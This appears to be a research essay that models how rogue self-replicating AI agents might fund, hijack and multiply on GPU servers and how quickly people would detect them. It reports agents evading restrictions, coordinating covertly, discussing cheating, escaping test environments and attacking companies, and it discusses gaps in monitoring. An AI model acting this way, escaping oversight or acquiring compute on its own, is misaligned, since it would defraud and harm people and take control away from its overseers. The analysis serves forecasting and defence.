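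The size of the weights matters even less to an agent that uses somebody else's running model, because the agent copies only its instructions and memory. Its growth depends on how many models it can reach and how much work they can do for it.

### How many suitable machines exist

No survey has counted the GPU servers that an agent could hijack. The best evidence is about Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. Many people leave their Ollama servers open to anyone on the internet.

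Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, searched for such servers daily from February 2025 to February 2026. They found about 10,500 to 16,800 on most days, and 16,059 on the last day. Over the year they saw 152,137 different internet addresses. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys, found 175,000 servers over 293 days, with a persistent core of 23,000 that produced most of the activity.

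The totals of 152,000 and 175,000 are far higher than the number of machines an agent could use at one time. Half of the addresses in Xu and colleagues' survey appeared on five days or fewer, and 26% on only one. Some of these addresses probably belonged to the same machines, which had changed address.

Most of these machines are also poorly suited to running a capable agent. The most common model in the survey has 135 million parameters, and by January 2026 about 6,400 servers a day were offering it. A model that small can run on a cheap computer without a GPU. People would not normally rent eight H100s to run it, though its size does not prove that the hardware is weak.

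An open model server is not necessarily a machine that an agent can take over, either. Anyone who can reach it can use its models and install others, but running other software, such as the agent itself, may require a further break-in. M therefore depends on what the population needs:

| What the population needs | Plausible number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Some use of an open model server | 10,000 to 25,000 | Daily surveys and the persistent core |
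| A machine for a compressed 27-billion-parameter model | Several hundred to a few thousand | Assumes 5% to 20% of open servers have a suitable GPU |
| An eight-GPU server for a trillion-parameter model | Tens to a few hundred | Assumes about 0.1% to 0.5% of open servers, plus some from company networks |

The lower two rows are based on judgement. The number in company networks is especially uncertain, because an agent that broke into one could reach machines that internet surveys don't cover. Guan and colleagues note that the kinds of GPU they used have shipped in the millions. If there were two million and an agent could take over one in a thousand, it would have 2,000 GPUs, enough for 250 eight-GPU servers. At one in a hundred, it would have 20,000 GPUs.

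The stock of hijackable machines is growing. Xu and colleagues' daily count rose by 53% in a year, and better small models make more machines useful. Owners do little to fix old installations. Of the servers running versions with one of five known flaws, at most 2.9% had been upgraded at the same address by the end of the survey.

A few companies could do much to reduce it, however. Ten cloud and hosting providers accounted for 47% of the survey's observations. Xu and colleagues suggest that these providers warn their customers and change the default settings on new servers. This would remove many easy targets without anyone having to find the agents first.

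A rogue population would also have to share the remaining machines with human criminals. Techzine's *first large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a criminal marketplace built on stolen access to AI models. Other intruders on a machine leave less computing power for an agent, and their activity may prompt the owner to investigate.

### Hijacked models in use

Attackers already run automated tools on other people's models. In June 2026, the security company Sysdig observed an attacker using an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. In October, another security company, Symantec, described an agent designed to carry out up to 100,000 actions without human approval.

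Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. That summer, the operators sent the decoy the agent's complete instructions, apparently expecting a real model to carry them out (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*). The agent was to look for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency.

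The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but that count covers all its traffic, most of which came from people or programs looking for services to use. It does not indicate how many machines this agent hijacked, and Poireault notes that the decoy never ran the agent's tools. The campaign is good evidence that criminals want to run agents at other people's expense, but it does not show how well this agent worked.

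People operated the agent and intended to collect the profits, so it wasn't a rogue population either. It was also meant to spread mining software, not copies of the model. A mining program that reached the decoy a day later seems to have been written for camera servers, which would generally be useless for running a large language model. An agent that borrows one model could hijack thousands of such machines and still have nowhere else to run a model.

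Stolen accounts with model companies can supply much more computing power than an open Ollama server. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that charges in some incidents passed $100,000 in a single day. Spending $100,000 a day would support more than 2,500 agents at $39 each, roughly the daily cost of moderate use of a leading open model. The agents would not need new servers, so their population could grow very quickly while the account stayed open.

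### How fast owners take machines back

The epidemic equation assumes that a hijacked machine stays hijacked. If owners recover a share δ of the machines each day, the equation becomes:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/M) − δI

The early growth rate is then β − δ, so the population grows only if each copy takes over machines faster than owners recover them. If recovered machines remain vulnerable, the population levels off at M × (1 − δ/β) machines.

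Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If the chance of detection were the same every day, and owners recovered machines as soon as they detected the intruder, δ would be 6.9%. The table shows the effect on populations that take different lengths of time to hijack each machine.

| Time each copy takes per new machine | Doubling time if owners recover none | Doubling time with a δ of 6.9% | Ceiling |
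|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 99% of M |
| 1 day | 17 hours | 18 hours | 93% of M |
| 1 week | 5 days | 9 days | 51% of M |
| 2 weeks | 10 days | About 11 months | 3% of M |

Air and colleagues argue that people investigating incidents by hand couldn't keep up with copies appearing every 30 to 60 minutes. The table supports this only if targets are as easy to find as they were in the tests. If each copy needed more than about two weeks to find and take over another GPU machine, ordinary detection would be enough to shrink the population.

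The true recovery rate could be well above or below 6.9% a day. The owner of an expensive GPU server has a strong reason to notice an intruder, since the owner's own jobs will slow down or fail. But many exposed machines get little attention. About 10% of the addresses in Xu and colleagues' survey appeared on at least 90 days, and such machines might stay hijacked for months. Agents would tend to collect on them as more careful owners recovered theirs.

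Stolen accounts are different because every request adds to a bill. Google found that charges at some organisations reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access. Charges of $100,000 a day would reach that total in ten days, although the two figures may come from different incidents. Fifty agents costing $39 a day each would add less than $2,000 to the daily bill, which a large company might overlook for much longer. An agent that tried to multiply as fast as the account allowed would probably lose access sooner.

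Owners can also repair a machine when they recover it. Each repair lowers M, so the population may rise, level off and then decline as it uses up its targets. New machines would partly replace the old ones. Xu and colleagues saw about 775 new addresses a day, almost exactly as many as disappeared, but only a small fraction of the new ones would have had suitable GPUs.

A population could combine hijacking with renting. Agents that freelance at half the human price and have work half the time might earn at most $185 a day per eight-H100 server, far below the daily rent of $526. On a hijacked server, all of that income is surplus. Three hijacked servers could therefore earn enough to rent a fourth, until the owners took the hijacked ones back.

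## The range of doubling times, and how published forecasts compare

A population of rogue agents on rented servers would double about every five weeks if it had the highest earnings and fewest shutdowns that the evidence plausibly supports. It would shrink if the agents earned only what agents have earned in real trials. On hijacked machines, the population might double in nine days, but it would soon run out of suitable machines.

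### Four cases

The rented cases assume eight-H100 servers at $526 a day, paid for 30 days at a time. The cycle length τ includes any wait for payment after those 30 days, but a server only has to survive the 30 days in which it earns. The doubling time is therefore:

doubling time = τ × ln 2 / (ln ρ − 30δ)

| Case | Return ratio (ρ) | Cycle length (τ) | Daily shutdown rate (δ) | Result | First limit |
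|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 0.28 | 47 days | 0.5% | Halves in about 23 days | Paying customers |
| Middle | 1.3 | 35 days | 0.3% | Doubles in about 141 days | Customers, at tens to a few hundred servers |
| Favourable | 1.9 | 30 days | 0.1% | Doubles in about 34 days | GPUs whose owners accept cryptocurrency |
| Hijacked | No rent | 7 days per new machine | 6.9% | Doubles in about 9 days | Reachable eight-GPU servers |

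In the unfavourable case, agents charge half as much as human freelancers, have work half the time, and wait as long to be paid as ordinary Fiverr sellers. Even these assumptions are optimistic for the agents of December 2026, most of which sold nothing when they had to find their own customers. A population with no income would lose all its servers as soon as its prepaid rent ran out.

In the middle case, each server must earn about $680 a day. Sixteen instances would earn slightly more than that at Claude Fable 5's success rate on freelance projects, if they always had a new commission waiting. Today's agents are much closer to the unfavourable case than to the middle one, which is named only for its place in the table.

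The favourable case doubles that success rate and assumes that both the customers and the GPU owners use cryptocurrency. If customers paid by card instead, the doubling time would rise from 34 days to 40. If identity checks meant that each new server needed its own account, at a cost of $5,000, the doubling time would rise from 34 days to 42 in the favourable case and from 141 to 210 in the middle case.

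Fraud could fund similar growth. Agents that earned three times their rent and lost 2% of their servers a day would double in number about every 42 days. Nobody has shown that agents can earn that much from fraud, and the income would be less regular than the formula assumes.

The hijacked case depends on a guess that each copy takes a week to find and take over another suitable machine. The doubling time could be a few hours if targets were as easy to find as in the tests, or most of a year if each copy took two weeks.

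### Which input is most uncertain

Most of the uncertainty for rented servers comes from the return ratio. The next table changes one input at a time from the middle case.

| Input | Range | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Return ratio | 0.28 to 1.9 | Shrinks at the low end; 44 days at the high end |
| Cycle length | 47 to 30 days | 189 to 121 days |
| Daily shutdown rate | 0.5% to 0.1% | 216 to 104 days |

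Only the return ratio determines whether the population grows at all. In the middle case, growth stops if earnings fall by 16%. Upwork's income per contract for generative AI work fell by 13% last year, and an earnings fall of that size would lengthen the doubling time from 141 days to about two years.

If hosts closed 90% of the servers at once every year, the population in the favourable case would still grow, with a long-run doubling time of about 49 days. The population in the middle case would shrink, because it doubles only 2.6 times a year and would need 3.3 doublings to recover.

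### The Rogue Replication Timeline

The most detailed published numbers come from a piece of fiction, *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025). It branches from an earlier scenario of very fast AI progress. In the story, a company releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model in mid-2026. Some people run it without adequate safeguards, and others deliberately send out copies with instructions to multiply. About 100,000 rogue instances are running by November 2026, and about a million by spring 2027.

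A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings. The later figure comes at the end of a chapter that runs to April, about five months after the first figure, so the population doubles roughly every 45 days. Growth before November would have been faster unless the first wave was very large. For example, if people had released 1,000 instances at the start of July, the number would have had to double every three weeks to reach 100,000 by mid-November.

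A separate analysis, the "Rogue AI Count Forecast", supplies the scenario's estimate of "saturation", the level at which bottlenecks make further growth difficult. In the story, about 70% of the instances concentrate on making money, legally or illegally, and spend most of what they earn on more computing power, which lets the population grow. Many of them start with money from the people who deployed them. Another 20% do cyberwarfare and start with resources from governments.

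With a 30-day cycle and a shutdown rate of 0.3% a day, doubling every 45 days requires a return ratio of about 1.7. But many of the instances in the story break the law, and governments pursue the most harmful ones, so the shutdown rate could be higher. At 2% a day, the required ratio would be about 2.9. Most of the instances that make money also pay part of their income to whoever deployed them. If these payments took a fifth of their surplus, the required ratio at the 0.3% shutdown rate would rise from 1.7 to 1.9, the same as in the favourable case.

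Profitable agents could therefore double their numbers every 45 days, though present agents could not sustain growth nearly that fast. It is still reasonable to expect growth in the scenario, because agents with sponsors can multiply before they make a profit, and people keep releasing new ones, so the total does not depend on the survival of any one group. Agents that spend their earnings on more copies would also come to outnumber those that spend them on something else.

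The size of the population is harder to accept than its speed, but judging it requires converting instances into servers.

### Instances, copies and GPUs

The hardware and money needed to run 100,000 instances can vary widely, because instances can share a copy of the weights, and one copy may need anything from part of a GPU to several linked servers.

| How 100,000 instances run | Copies of the weights | H100s | Cost per day |
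|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on each eight-H100 server | 2,000 | 16,000 | $1.1 million |
| 16 on each eight-H100 server | 6,250 | 50,000 | $3.3 million |
| One on each eight-H100 server | 100,000 | 800,000 | $53 million |
| Accounts with model companies, at $39 a day each | None of their own | Shared with other customers | $3.9 million |

Growth rates measured in instances and in servers match only if the number of instances per server stays the same. Going from 16 instances per server to 32 doubles the population's instance count without adding any servers. The extra instances might not earn anything if there is no more work for them to do.

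When agents move to a larger model, their hardware use grows faster than their number. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a stolen model called Agent-2 quickly replaces most of the existing rogue population in early 2027. If each Agent-2 instance needed twice as much hardware as the instance it replaced, the population's GPU use would rise twentyfold while the number of instances rose tenfold. GPU use would then double every 35 days instead of every 45.

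At 16 to 50 instances per server, the scenario's November population would need 2,000 to 6,250 servers. Lawful freelance work would probably support a few hundred servers at most, and crime a few thousand. Running the million instances of spring 2027 would cost $11 million to $33 million a day. Business email compromise, ransomware and cryptocurrency theft together bring in about $19 million a day, so agents would need large new sources of income or sponsors to cover the difference. A government could easily pay the $0.2 million to $0.7 million a day for the cyberwarfare share in November, but agents it still controlled would not be rogue.

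### The forecast and the events of 2026

November 2026 has passed without a confirmed self-sustaining population of any size. A secret population would not match the forecast either, because in the story governments have already assembled teams to track the rogue AIs, and the news has caused a brief public panic. On 1 September, Perrigo (2026) wrote in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* that an AI escape "could be on the horizon". Five weeks later, Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical.

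The closest real number comes from the attack on Hugging Face, which Wijk and colleagues investigated. According to *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026), OpenAI ran "tens of thousands" of instances in July, and 1,196 of them found the unsanctioned message board through which agents coordinated. More than 700 used it to discuss cheating. The number of agents involved was about 1% of the scenario's figure for November. But OpenAI had started these instances on its own machines and was paying for them. The number involved grew as existing agents found the board, so it doesn't show how fast agents could add servers of their own.

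The Stepback's *Rogue AI aren't science fiction anymore* lists the summer's other incidents. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three companies, and Meta reported that one of its models had attacked an outside target during a test. Researchers at Frontier Security said that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had escaped an isolated test environment. None of these incidents caused serious harm. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counted three major escapes by early September. Neither list includes an agent that went on to rent its own servers.

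Kimi K3's release as an open-weight model in July closely matched the event that starts the wave in the scenario, yet no known wave followed. One case cannot establish why, but the outcome is consistent with the trials in which capable agents could not find customers. A lack of people willing to give agents money and let them act on their own may also have contributed.

The Stepback points out that the public knows about most of the incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. An agent that someone ran privately from downloaded weights would have no such company to disclose what it did. Small populations could therefore exist without the public knowing, but one that spends more than a million dollars a day hardly could.

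Nobody should judge a scenario only by whether its dates come true. *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* describes a plan to write one or two specific scenarios, wait a few months, and use what comes true to improve the method. Exponential growth also makes any count very sensitive to the starting date. At a doubling time of 45 days, a population that started growing 18 months late would be about 4,000 times smaller than forecast on any given day, even if the rest of the forecast were right.

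Forecasts of AI capability do move by that much. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought events were running "somewhat slower" than in that scenario, from which the rogue timeline branches. A few months later, the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, reported that he had brought one forecast forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. That forecast is for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Faster progress in software would not necessarily bring self-funding forward by the same amount, since the agents in the business trials could already write software.

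Another forecast has passed its date. The *Rogue AI Agent Tracker* is a website that scores news and research items on the capabilities agents would need to escape control. In June 2026, its best guess for the arrival of self-sustaining AI was 16 August, with a range of 37 to 98 days, and the latest date in that range has also passed. One of the items it scored was the Toronto worm experiment, which is good evidence that agents can copy themselves but almost no evidence that they can pay for the computers they run on. An index that adds up capabilities can therefore rise steadily while the return ratio stays near zero.

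### How large a population could become

Ånestrand expected the rogue population to be limited even within the scenario. Commenting on the scenario, he wrote that he had first thought the effects would be larger, but that Agent-2 was too big a model for the population to exceed "a few million instances at most". His reasoning is sound but incomplete. Each copy of a large model takes up expensive GPUs, so a population of large models reaches the limits of the available hardware sooner than a population of small ones.

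Three million instances would need 480,000 H100s at 50 instances per server, or 1.5 million at 16. Renting them would cost $32 million to $99 million a day. At today's prices, income would therefore limit the population long before hardware did. The hardware limit is also flexible, because switching to a smaller model such as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next could cut these figures by three-quarters.

Ånestrand also expects rogue agents to trail the best models by a few months, because they would depend mainly on open weights. In the scenario, the gap closes when stolen Agent-2 weights reach the black market. Without such a theft, rogue agents would keep competing for work against stronger models, which would hold down the return ratio.

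Some researchers who have debated whether anyone could stop autonomous replication are more pessimistic about the agents' prospects. They think the world could shut rogue agents out of most of the GPU supply, even if it could not eliminate them all, and they doubt that the agents could obtain even 5% of all GPUs. Their best argument is that the supply is easier to control than the agents are. A few companies make the most powerful chips, and if rogue agents became a serious problem, those companies and their governments could watch more closely where new chips went, while old chips would gradually matter less. A larger population of agents would also be easier to detect.

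The reply is that many GPUs are already in circulation with little record of who has them. Some hosts rent out eight-GPU servers with almost no checks, agents could hire people to buy hardware, and a country that wanted the business could keep its rules loose. This argument is persuasive for a population running on a few hundred servers. It is much weaker evidence that agents could compete with large companies for GPUs, and most people who make the argument do not claim that they could.

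A companion piece to the *Rogue Replication Timeline* considers Agent-4, a far more capable model that might stay hidden after escaping to avoid provoking a worldwide shutdown of GPUs. Such an agent would deliberately grow more slowly than it could afford to, perhaps accepting a doubling time of a year to reduce shutdowns, and its numbers would be a poor guide to how dangerous it was. Because the formula assumes that agents spend every surplus dollar on more servers, this is a reason not to use it for agents much more capable than today's.

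*The Next Ecology* raises the possibility that self-replicating models would also improve themselves, using methods suited to whatever hardware they had. If they succeeded, their return ratio could rise rather than fall as the population grew. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, by contrast, rogue AIs can only retrain existing models slightly and improve the software around them, and they remain well behind the leading companies.

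### Where the forecasts disagree

The main disagreement is over how many GPUs agents could obtain and keep or, in terms of the formula, how quickly the shutdown rate would rise and the return ratio would fall as the population grew. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* assumes that governments cannot close rogue servers fast enough to stop growth unless they close most data centres. The sceptics in the replication debate expect governments and chip companies to impose a much lower ceiling. Ånestrand's limit of a few million, which comes from the size of the model, lies between unlimited growth and that ceiling.

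Both sides mostly assume that the agents have income. The debate about GPU supply starts from that assumption, and in the scenario most of the agents earn money from the start. *AI shutdown stops being a reliable universal control by roughly 2027–2032* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) is closer to present conditions. It argues that identity checks and the difficulty of operating for long periods do more than any lack of ability to stop today's leading models from replicating on their own. But an agent that passed every check would still need customers. At a return ratio of 0.28, the population would not grow even if accounts were free and no agents were shut down.

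The dispute over GPU supply will matter much more if agents become profitable. Even a population at the upper end of what crime might support, around 3,000 servers, would use only 24,000 GPUs. That is about 1% of the world's suitable chips if there are only two million, and there are probably many more. Both optimists and pessimists about GPU controls could therefore accept that a population of that size is possible.

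## When the growth would become visible

A population with 3,000 servers could defraud thousands of people and still use less than a thousandth of the world's AI computing power. People would therefore notice what the agents did long before the agents showed up in computing statistics.

Within days, someone could notice an anomaly, such as an odd bill or a burst of spam, but they may well blame an ordinary criminal or a software fault. Within weeks or months, someone could recognise that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. At present earnings, the population would probably never grow large enough for its computing to stand out against the ordinary, legitimate use of AI computing power.

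### The world's supply of AI computing

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the AI chips sold worldwide at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling roughly every seven months. Later estimates are higher. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 17.1 million, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives about 20 million for the end of 2025. Only 12 to 16 million of those were in operation, because new chips take months to install.

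Epoch AI expected computing capacity to grow two- to threefold during 2026, which would increase the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation to roughly 32 to 48 million by December.

The other method starts from the 99 large AI data centres in Epoch AI's database, whose computing equipment can draw a total of 15.7 gigawatts. The five largest have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. At that ratio, all 99 would have about 17 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute on 3 December, with a range of 30% to 79%. That implies a world total of about 38 million, with a plausible range of 22 to 57 million. The calculations below use 40 million.

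### How long it takes to reach 1%

Suppose a population starts with ten eight-GPU servers, or 80 H100s. If the world total is 15 million H100s, the population needs 150,000 to reach 1%, which takes about 10.9 doublings. That is five months if each doubling takes 14 days and eleven months if each takes 30. If the world total is 40 million, 1% is 400,000 and the population needs 12.3 doublings. The larger total adds only three weeks at the faster rate and six at the slower one, so errors in the world total don't change the timing much.

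Growth in background use matters more. A population's share of the total doubles only as fast as it outgrows everyone else:

doubling time of the share = 1 / (1/T − 1/B)

T is the population's doubling time and B is the world total's, about 212 days. A population that doubles every 30 days doubles its share of the world total every 35 days. The table also includes the favourable and middle cases for rented servers, in which the population doubles every 34 and 141 days respectively.

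| Population doubles every | 1% of 15 million | 1% of 40 million | 1% of a total that starts at 40 million and keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 5 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 30 days | 11 months | 12 months | 14 months |
| 34 days | 12 months | 14 months | 16 months |
| 141 days | 4.2 years | 4.7 years | 14 years |

In the middle case, the population grows only slightly faster than the world's computing capacity. If identity checks also forced it to pay $5,000 for each new server's account, it would double every 210 days and its share of that capacity would hardly change. A slower-growing population would shrink as a share of the total even as it added servers. World capacity can't keep growing this fast forever, so the 14-year figure shouldn't be taken literally.

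### Why the money would run out first

At $2.74 an hour per GPU, 150,000 H100s would cost about $9.9 million a day, and 400,000 would cost $26 million. The larger sum is more than business email compromise, ransomware and cryptocurrency theft bring in combined.

Even the roughly 3,000 servers that crime might support would contain only 24,000 H100s, or 0.06% of 40 million. In the favourable case, a population starting with ten servers would reach that size in about nine months if it could find the income and the machines. It would then stop growing, at about a seventeenth of the 1% mark.

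A very wealthy sponsor, or a new source of income that nobody has yet demonstrated, could let a population grow further. Either would also be hard to hide, because it would have to supply $26 million a day.

### Whether 1% would stand out

Even a population that reached 1% might not be visible in published totals, which mostly count chips that manufacturers have delivered. If a rogue agent rents a GPU that a company would otherwise have rented, the total stays the same.

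The estimates are also far too rough. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* records who owns chips but not who uses them, and it lists a significant minority of the chips under "Other".

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) is the closest thing to a count of chip users. It covers the five developers with the most computing power, which together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The estimate for OpenAI alone ranges from 1.25 to 2.19 million, a spread more than twice the 400,000 H100s in question. Users the explorer doesn't list had several million more.

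Electricity use would not reveal the agents either. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre's total draw is roughly twice that of its chips, so 400,000 H100s would need about 560 megawatts. A new site of that size would be easy to see from a satellite, but rented servers would be scattered among existing buildings. According to Epoch AI, average consumption at large AI data centres is usually 60% to 80% of capacity, and a 1% change would not be noticeable within that variation.

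Extra demand for GPUs raises rents, but this would be a poor clue that a rogue population was growing. The world is now adding more than 100,000 H100-equivalents a day, so a population of 24,000 GPUs would absorb less than six hours of new supply. Anyone who noticed higher rents would also have more likely explanations, such as demand from AI companies. Rents rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI attributes this mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI.

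### Smaller markets and single providers

If a population can rent from only some sellers, its size is better compared with the computing those sellers offer than with the world total. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Four of the five rent out computing, but large customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic take much of it.

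The other 29% came to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies own a good part of that. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million, although this includes chips rented from abroad. SpaceX's AI division had about 600,000 more. Neoclouds own much of the rest, and many of their machines are on long contracts.

Nobody seems to have measured how much computing a new, small customer could rent at short notice. One million H100-equivalents is a reasonable guess for late 2026, given that supply has eased since the spring. A population starting with 80 GPUs would reach one per cent of that, or 10,000 GPUs, in seven doublings, which would take about eight months in the favourable case and 2.7 years in the middle one. Renting that many would cost $658,000 a day, which lawful work probably couldn't cover but crime might.

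A single provider would see a much larger share much sooner. If the first ten servers were all with a company that had 1,000 GPUs, they would account for 8% of its GPUs from the first day. On the Akash marketplace, where customers were using only 84 GPUs in early 2026, ten servers would have almost doubled usage.

Being a large customer isn't suspicious, however. The provider would receive $5,260 a day on time and would probably welcome the business. But an account that large gives a provider a reason to learn who the customer is, and some would ask. Agents could also rent one server from each of ten companies, which would be less than 1% of each company's machines. They would then have to pass ten sets of checks and keep ten hosts satisfied.

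### Earlier signs

Rogue agents would leave traces outside the computing market from the start. Different organisations would hold these traces, most of which would look like something more familiar than rogue AI activity.

| Sign | Who would see it first | How soon | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints of spam or fraud | Victims, email providers, banks, police | Days | A scam, but rarely the machine behind it |
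| Payments on public ledgers | Tracing companies and stablecoin issuers | Minutes to appear, often much longer to interpret | Links between wallets |
| Network traffic | Hosts and owners of attacked machines | Days, if the agents attack anyone | An intruder |
| Requests to a hosted model | The model company | Possibly the same day | The agent's plans |
| A captured copy | Whoever examines the machine | Unpredictable | Instructions, memory and perhaps wallet keys |

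Agents that bother many people draw complaints quickly, as one agent's spam did in Bottleneck Labs' September trial. The number of complaints would depend on the kind of fraud. To pay for ten servers, agents that took $200 from each victim would need 26 victims a day, or about 9,600 a year. Agents that tricked companies into sending large payments would need only one success every 25 days, or about fifteen a year, at the FBI's average loss of $129,000 per complaint. The FBI's figures imply more than 21,000 such complaints a year, so fifteen more would not stand out.

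Ledger records are complete and permanent, so they are excellent evidence once an investigator knows where to start, but they are less useful for detecting growth in the first place. Rent for ten servers is about $158,000 a month, which would be obvious on x402 because it is at least 14 times what Hodge estimates agents currently pay through it. The same payments made as ordinary stablecoin transfers would be tiny compared with the amount of USDT in circulation.

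Network traffic exposes agents that attack other machines but reveals very little about agents that write reports for clients. Agents that run through accounts with a model company are the easiest to recognise, because the company can read their requests.

A captured copy is the most convincing sign because it can establish what the intruder is. Symantec obtained an agent's complete instructions when the agent's operators sent them to a decoy. An investigator could read an account-based agent's text files. But a host that closes an account for an unpaid bill has no particular reason to examine the files, and the evidence may be gone once the host rents the machine to someone else.

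No organisation appears to routinely combine all these signs. The T3 Financial Crime Unit combines a few of them, and police can order a host to identify a customer, but these arrangements usually begin with a known crime. A bank that finds one odd account, a host that closes one server and an email provider that blocks one sender can each consider their own problem solved. Wider information sharing would help, but it raises the same privacy objection as identity checks.

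### The timing of the Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best available evidence of how long recognition can take. It is useful only for timing, because the agents ran on OpenAI's own computers and had no rent to pay.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unsanctioned message between agents to 12 May. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) dates a failed attempt to get around restrictions to 8 May, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

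| Date | Event | Days since 12 May |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access | About 14 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, but misses its wider meaning | 54 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the intruders | 62 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an autonomous AI agent | 65 |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and uncover the agents | 68 |
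| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack | 69 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 70 |

Staff saw the anomaly after two weeks but did not recognize what it meant until almost ten weeks had passed. In between, the people who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May. They all worked for one company, which had complete records and a strong reason to protect its own systems. Hosts, banks and police in different countries would find it harder to connect what they knew.

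Hugging Face was much quicker to recognise an agent. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the first recovered action in the campaign to 9 July and the first entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July. The company cut off access on 13 July and, within a week of the first recovered action, announced that an AI agent was responsible. An organisation under attack can evidently recognise an agent in days if it keeps good records and checks them.

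But Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. It had reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI revealed whose they were five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The two companies had been in contact on 16 July without realising they were dealing with the same incident. Willison reports that they made the connection when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and learned that it had already done so because the attackers had used them.

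A rogue population would have no developer to come forward with the details its victims couldn't see. Without a developer's account, Hugging Face would have known that an agent had attacked it, but might not have been able to tell whether that agent was one of ten or one of ten thousand.

The 68-day figure may also be too pessimistic. OpenAI did not run its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning during these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, at least a week earlier than the alert that uncovered them. Strange behaviour is also less likely to raise suspicion during a hacking test, because people expect it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. This is a large improvement for agents that a company runs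 itself, but nobody would be reading the reasoning of an agent on a privately rented server.

Recognizing the problem did not immediately show how large it was either. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that the outside investigators spent six days on a narrow part of the incident and relied heavily on AI agents, which sometimes missed evidence. None of the roughly 1,200 agents involved in the incident had alerted OpenAI.

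AI can still make this work much faster. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it analysed its records in hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model instead.

### How long recognition might take

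A simple calculation shows how growth affects the time to recognition. Each running server has some small daily chance, p, of producing a clue that someone correctly identifies as the work of a rogue agent. If the population starts with N₀ servers and grows at a daily rate g, the average number of such clues reaches one when the population has this many servers:

N = N₀ + g/p

There is then a 63% chance that someone has recognised the agents. The formula implies that if two populations leave clues at the same rate, people will recognise the faster-growing one sooner but at a larger size.

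Nobody knows the value of p. Suppose one in 30 server closures leads someone to examine the machine and realise what was on it. A server in the middle case has a 0.3% daily chance of closure, so p would be 0.01%. The table uses the same assumption for the other cases, each starting with ten servers. The figures for the hijacked case are based on a total of 200 suitable machines.

| Case | Doubling time | First anomaly | Recognition | Servers by then |
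|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful work, middle case | 141 days | Months, if at all | About 12 months | About 60 |
| Lawful work, favourable case | 34 days | Months, if at all | About 7 months | About 620 |
| Fraud, at three times the rent | 42 days | Days | About 11 weeks | About 35 |
| Hijacked servers | 9 days | Days | About 3 weeks | About 35 |

The populations that break the law are found while they are still small, mainly because owners and hosts take back their servers so often, and each closure gives someone another chance to investigate. The quiet population in the favourable case is the hardest to detect. It would probably run out of GPUs it could buy with cryptocurrency before it had 620 servers, but a population that had stopped growing could go unrecognised even longer.

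In the unfavourable case, where agents earn about a quarter of their server rent, a population starting on ten servers would die out within months, with only about a 5% chance that anyone would ever recognise it. Several populations could therefore fail without the public knowing.

These times depend heavily on the one-in-30 guess. If hosts recognised an agent in one closure out of three, growth in the middle case would become visible in less than three months, when the population had about 15 servers. If they recognised an agent in one closure out of 300, it would take more than two years, and the population would have about 500 servers by then. Training a host's abuse staff to check for agents could therefore do more for early detection than any improvement in estimates of world computing.

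The first recognition matters most, because it would probably make the other copies easier to find.

### Growth during a delay

The damage that a delay does depends on the doubling time. Over a delay of D days, a population that doubles every T days multiplies by:

2^(D/T)

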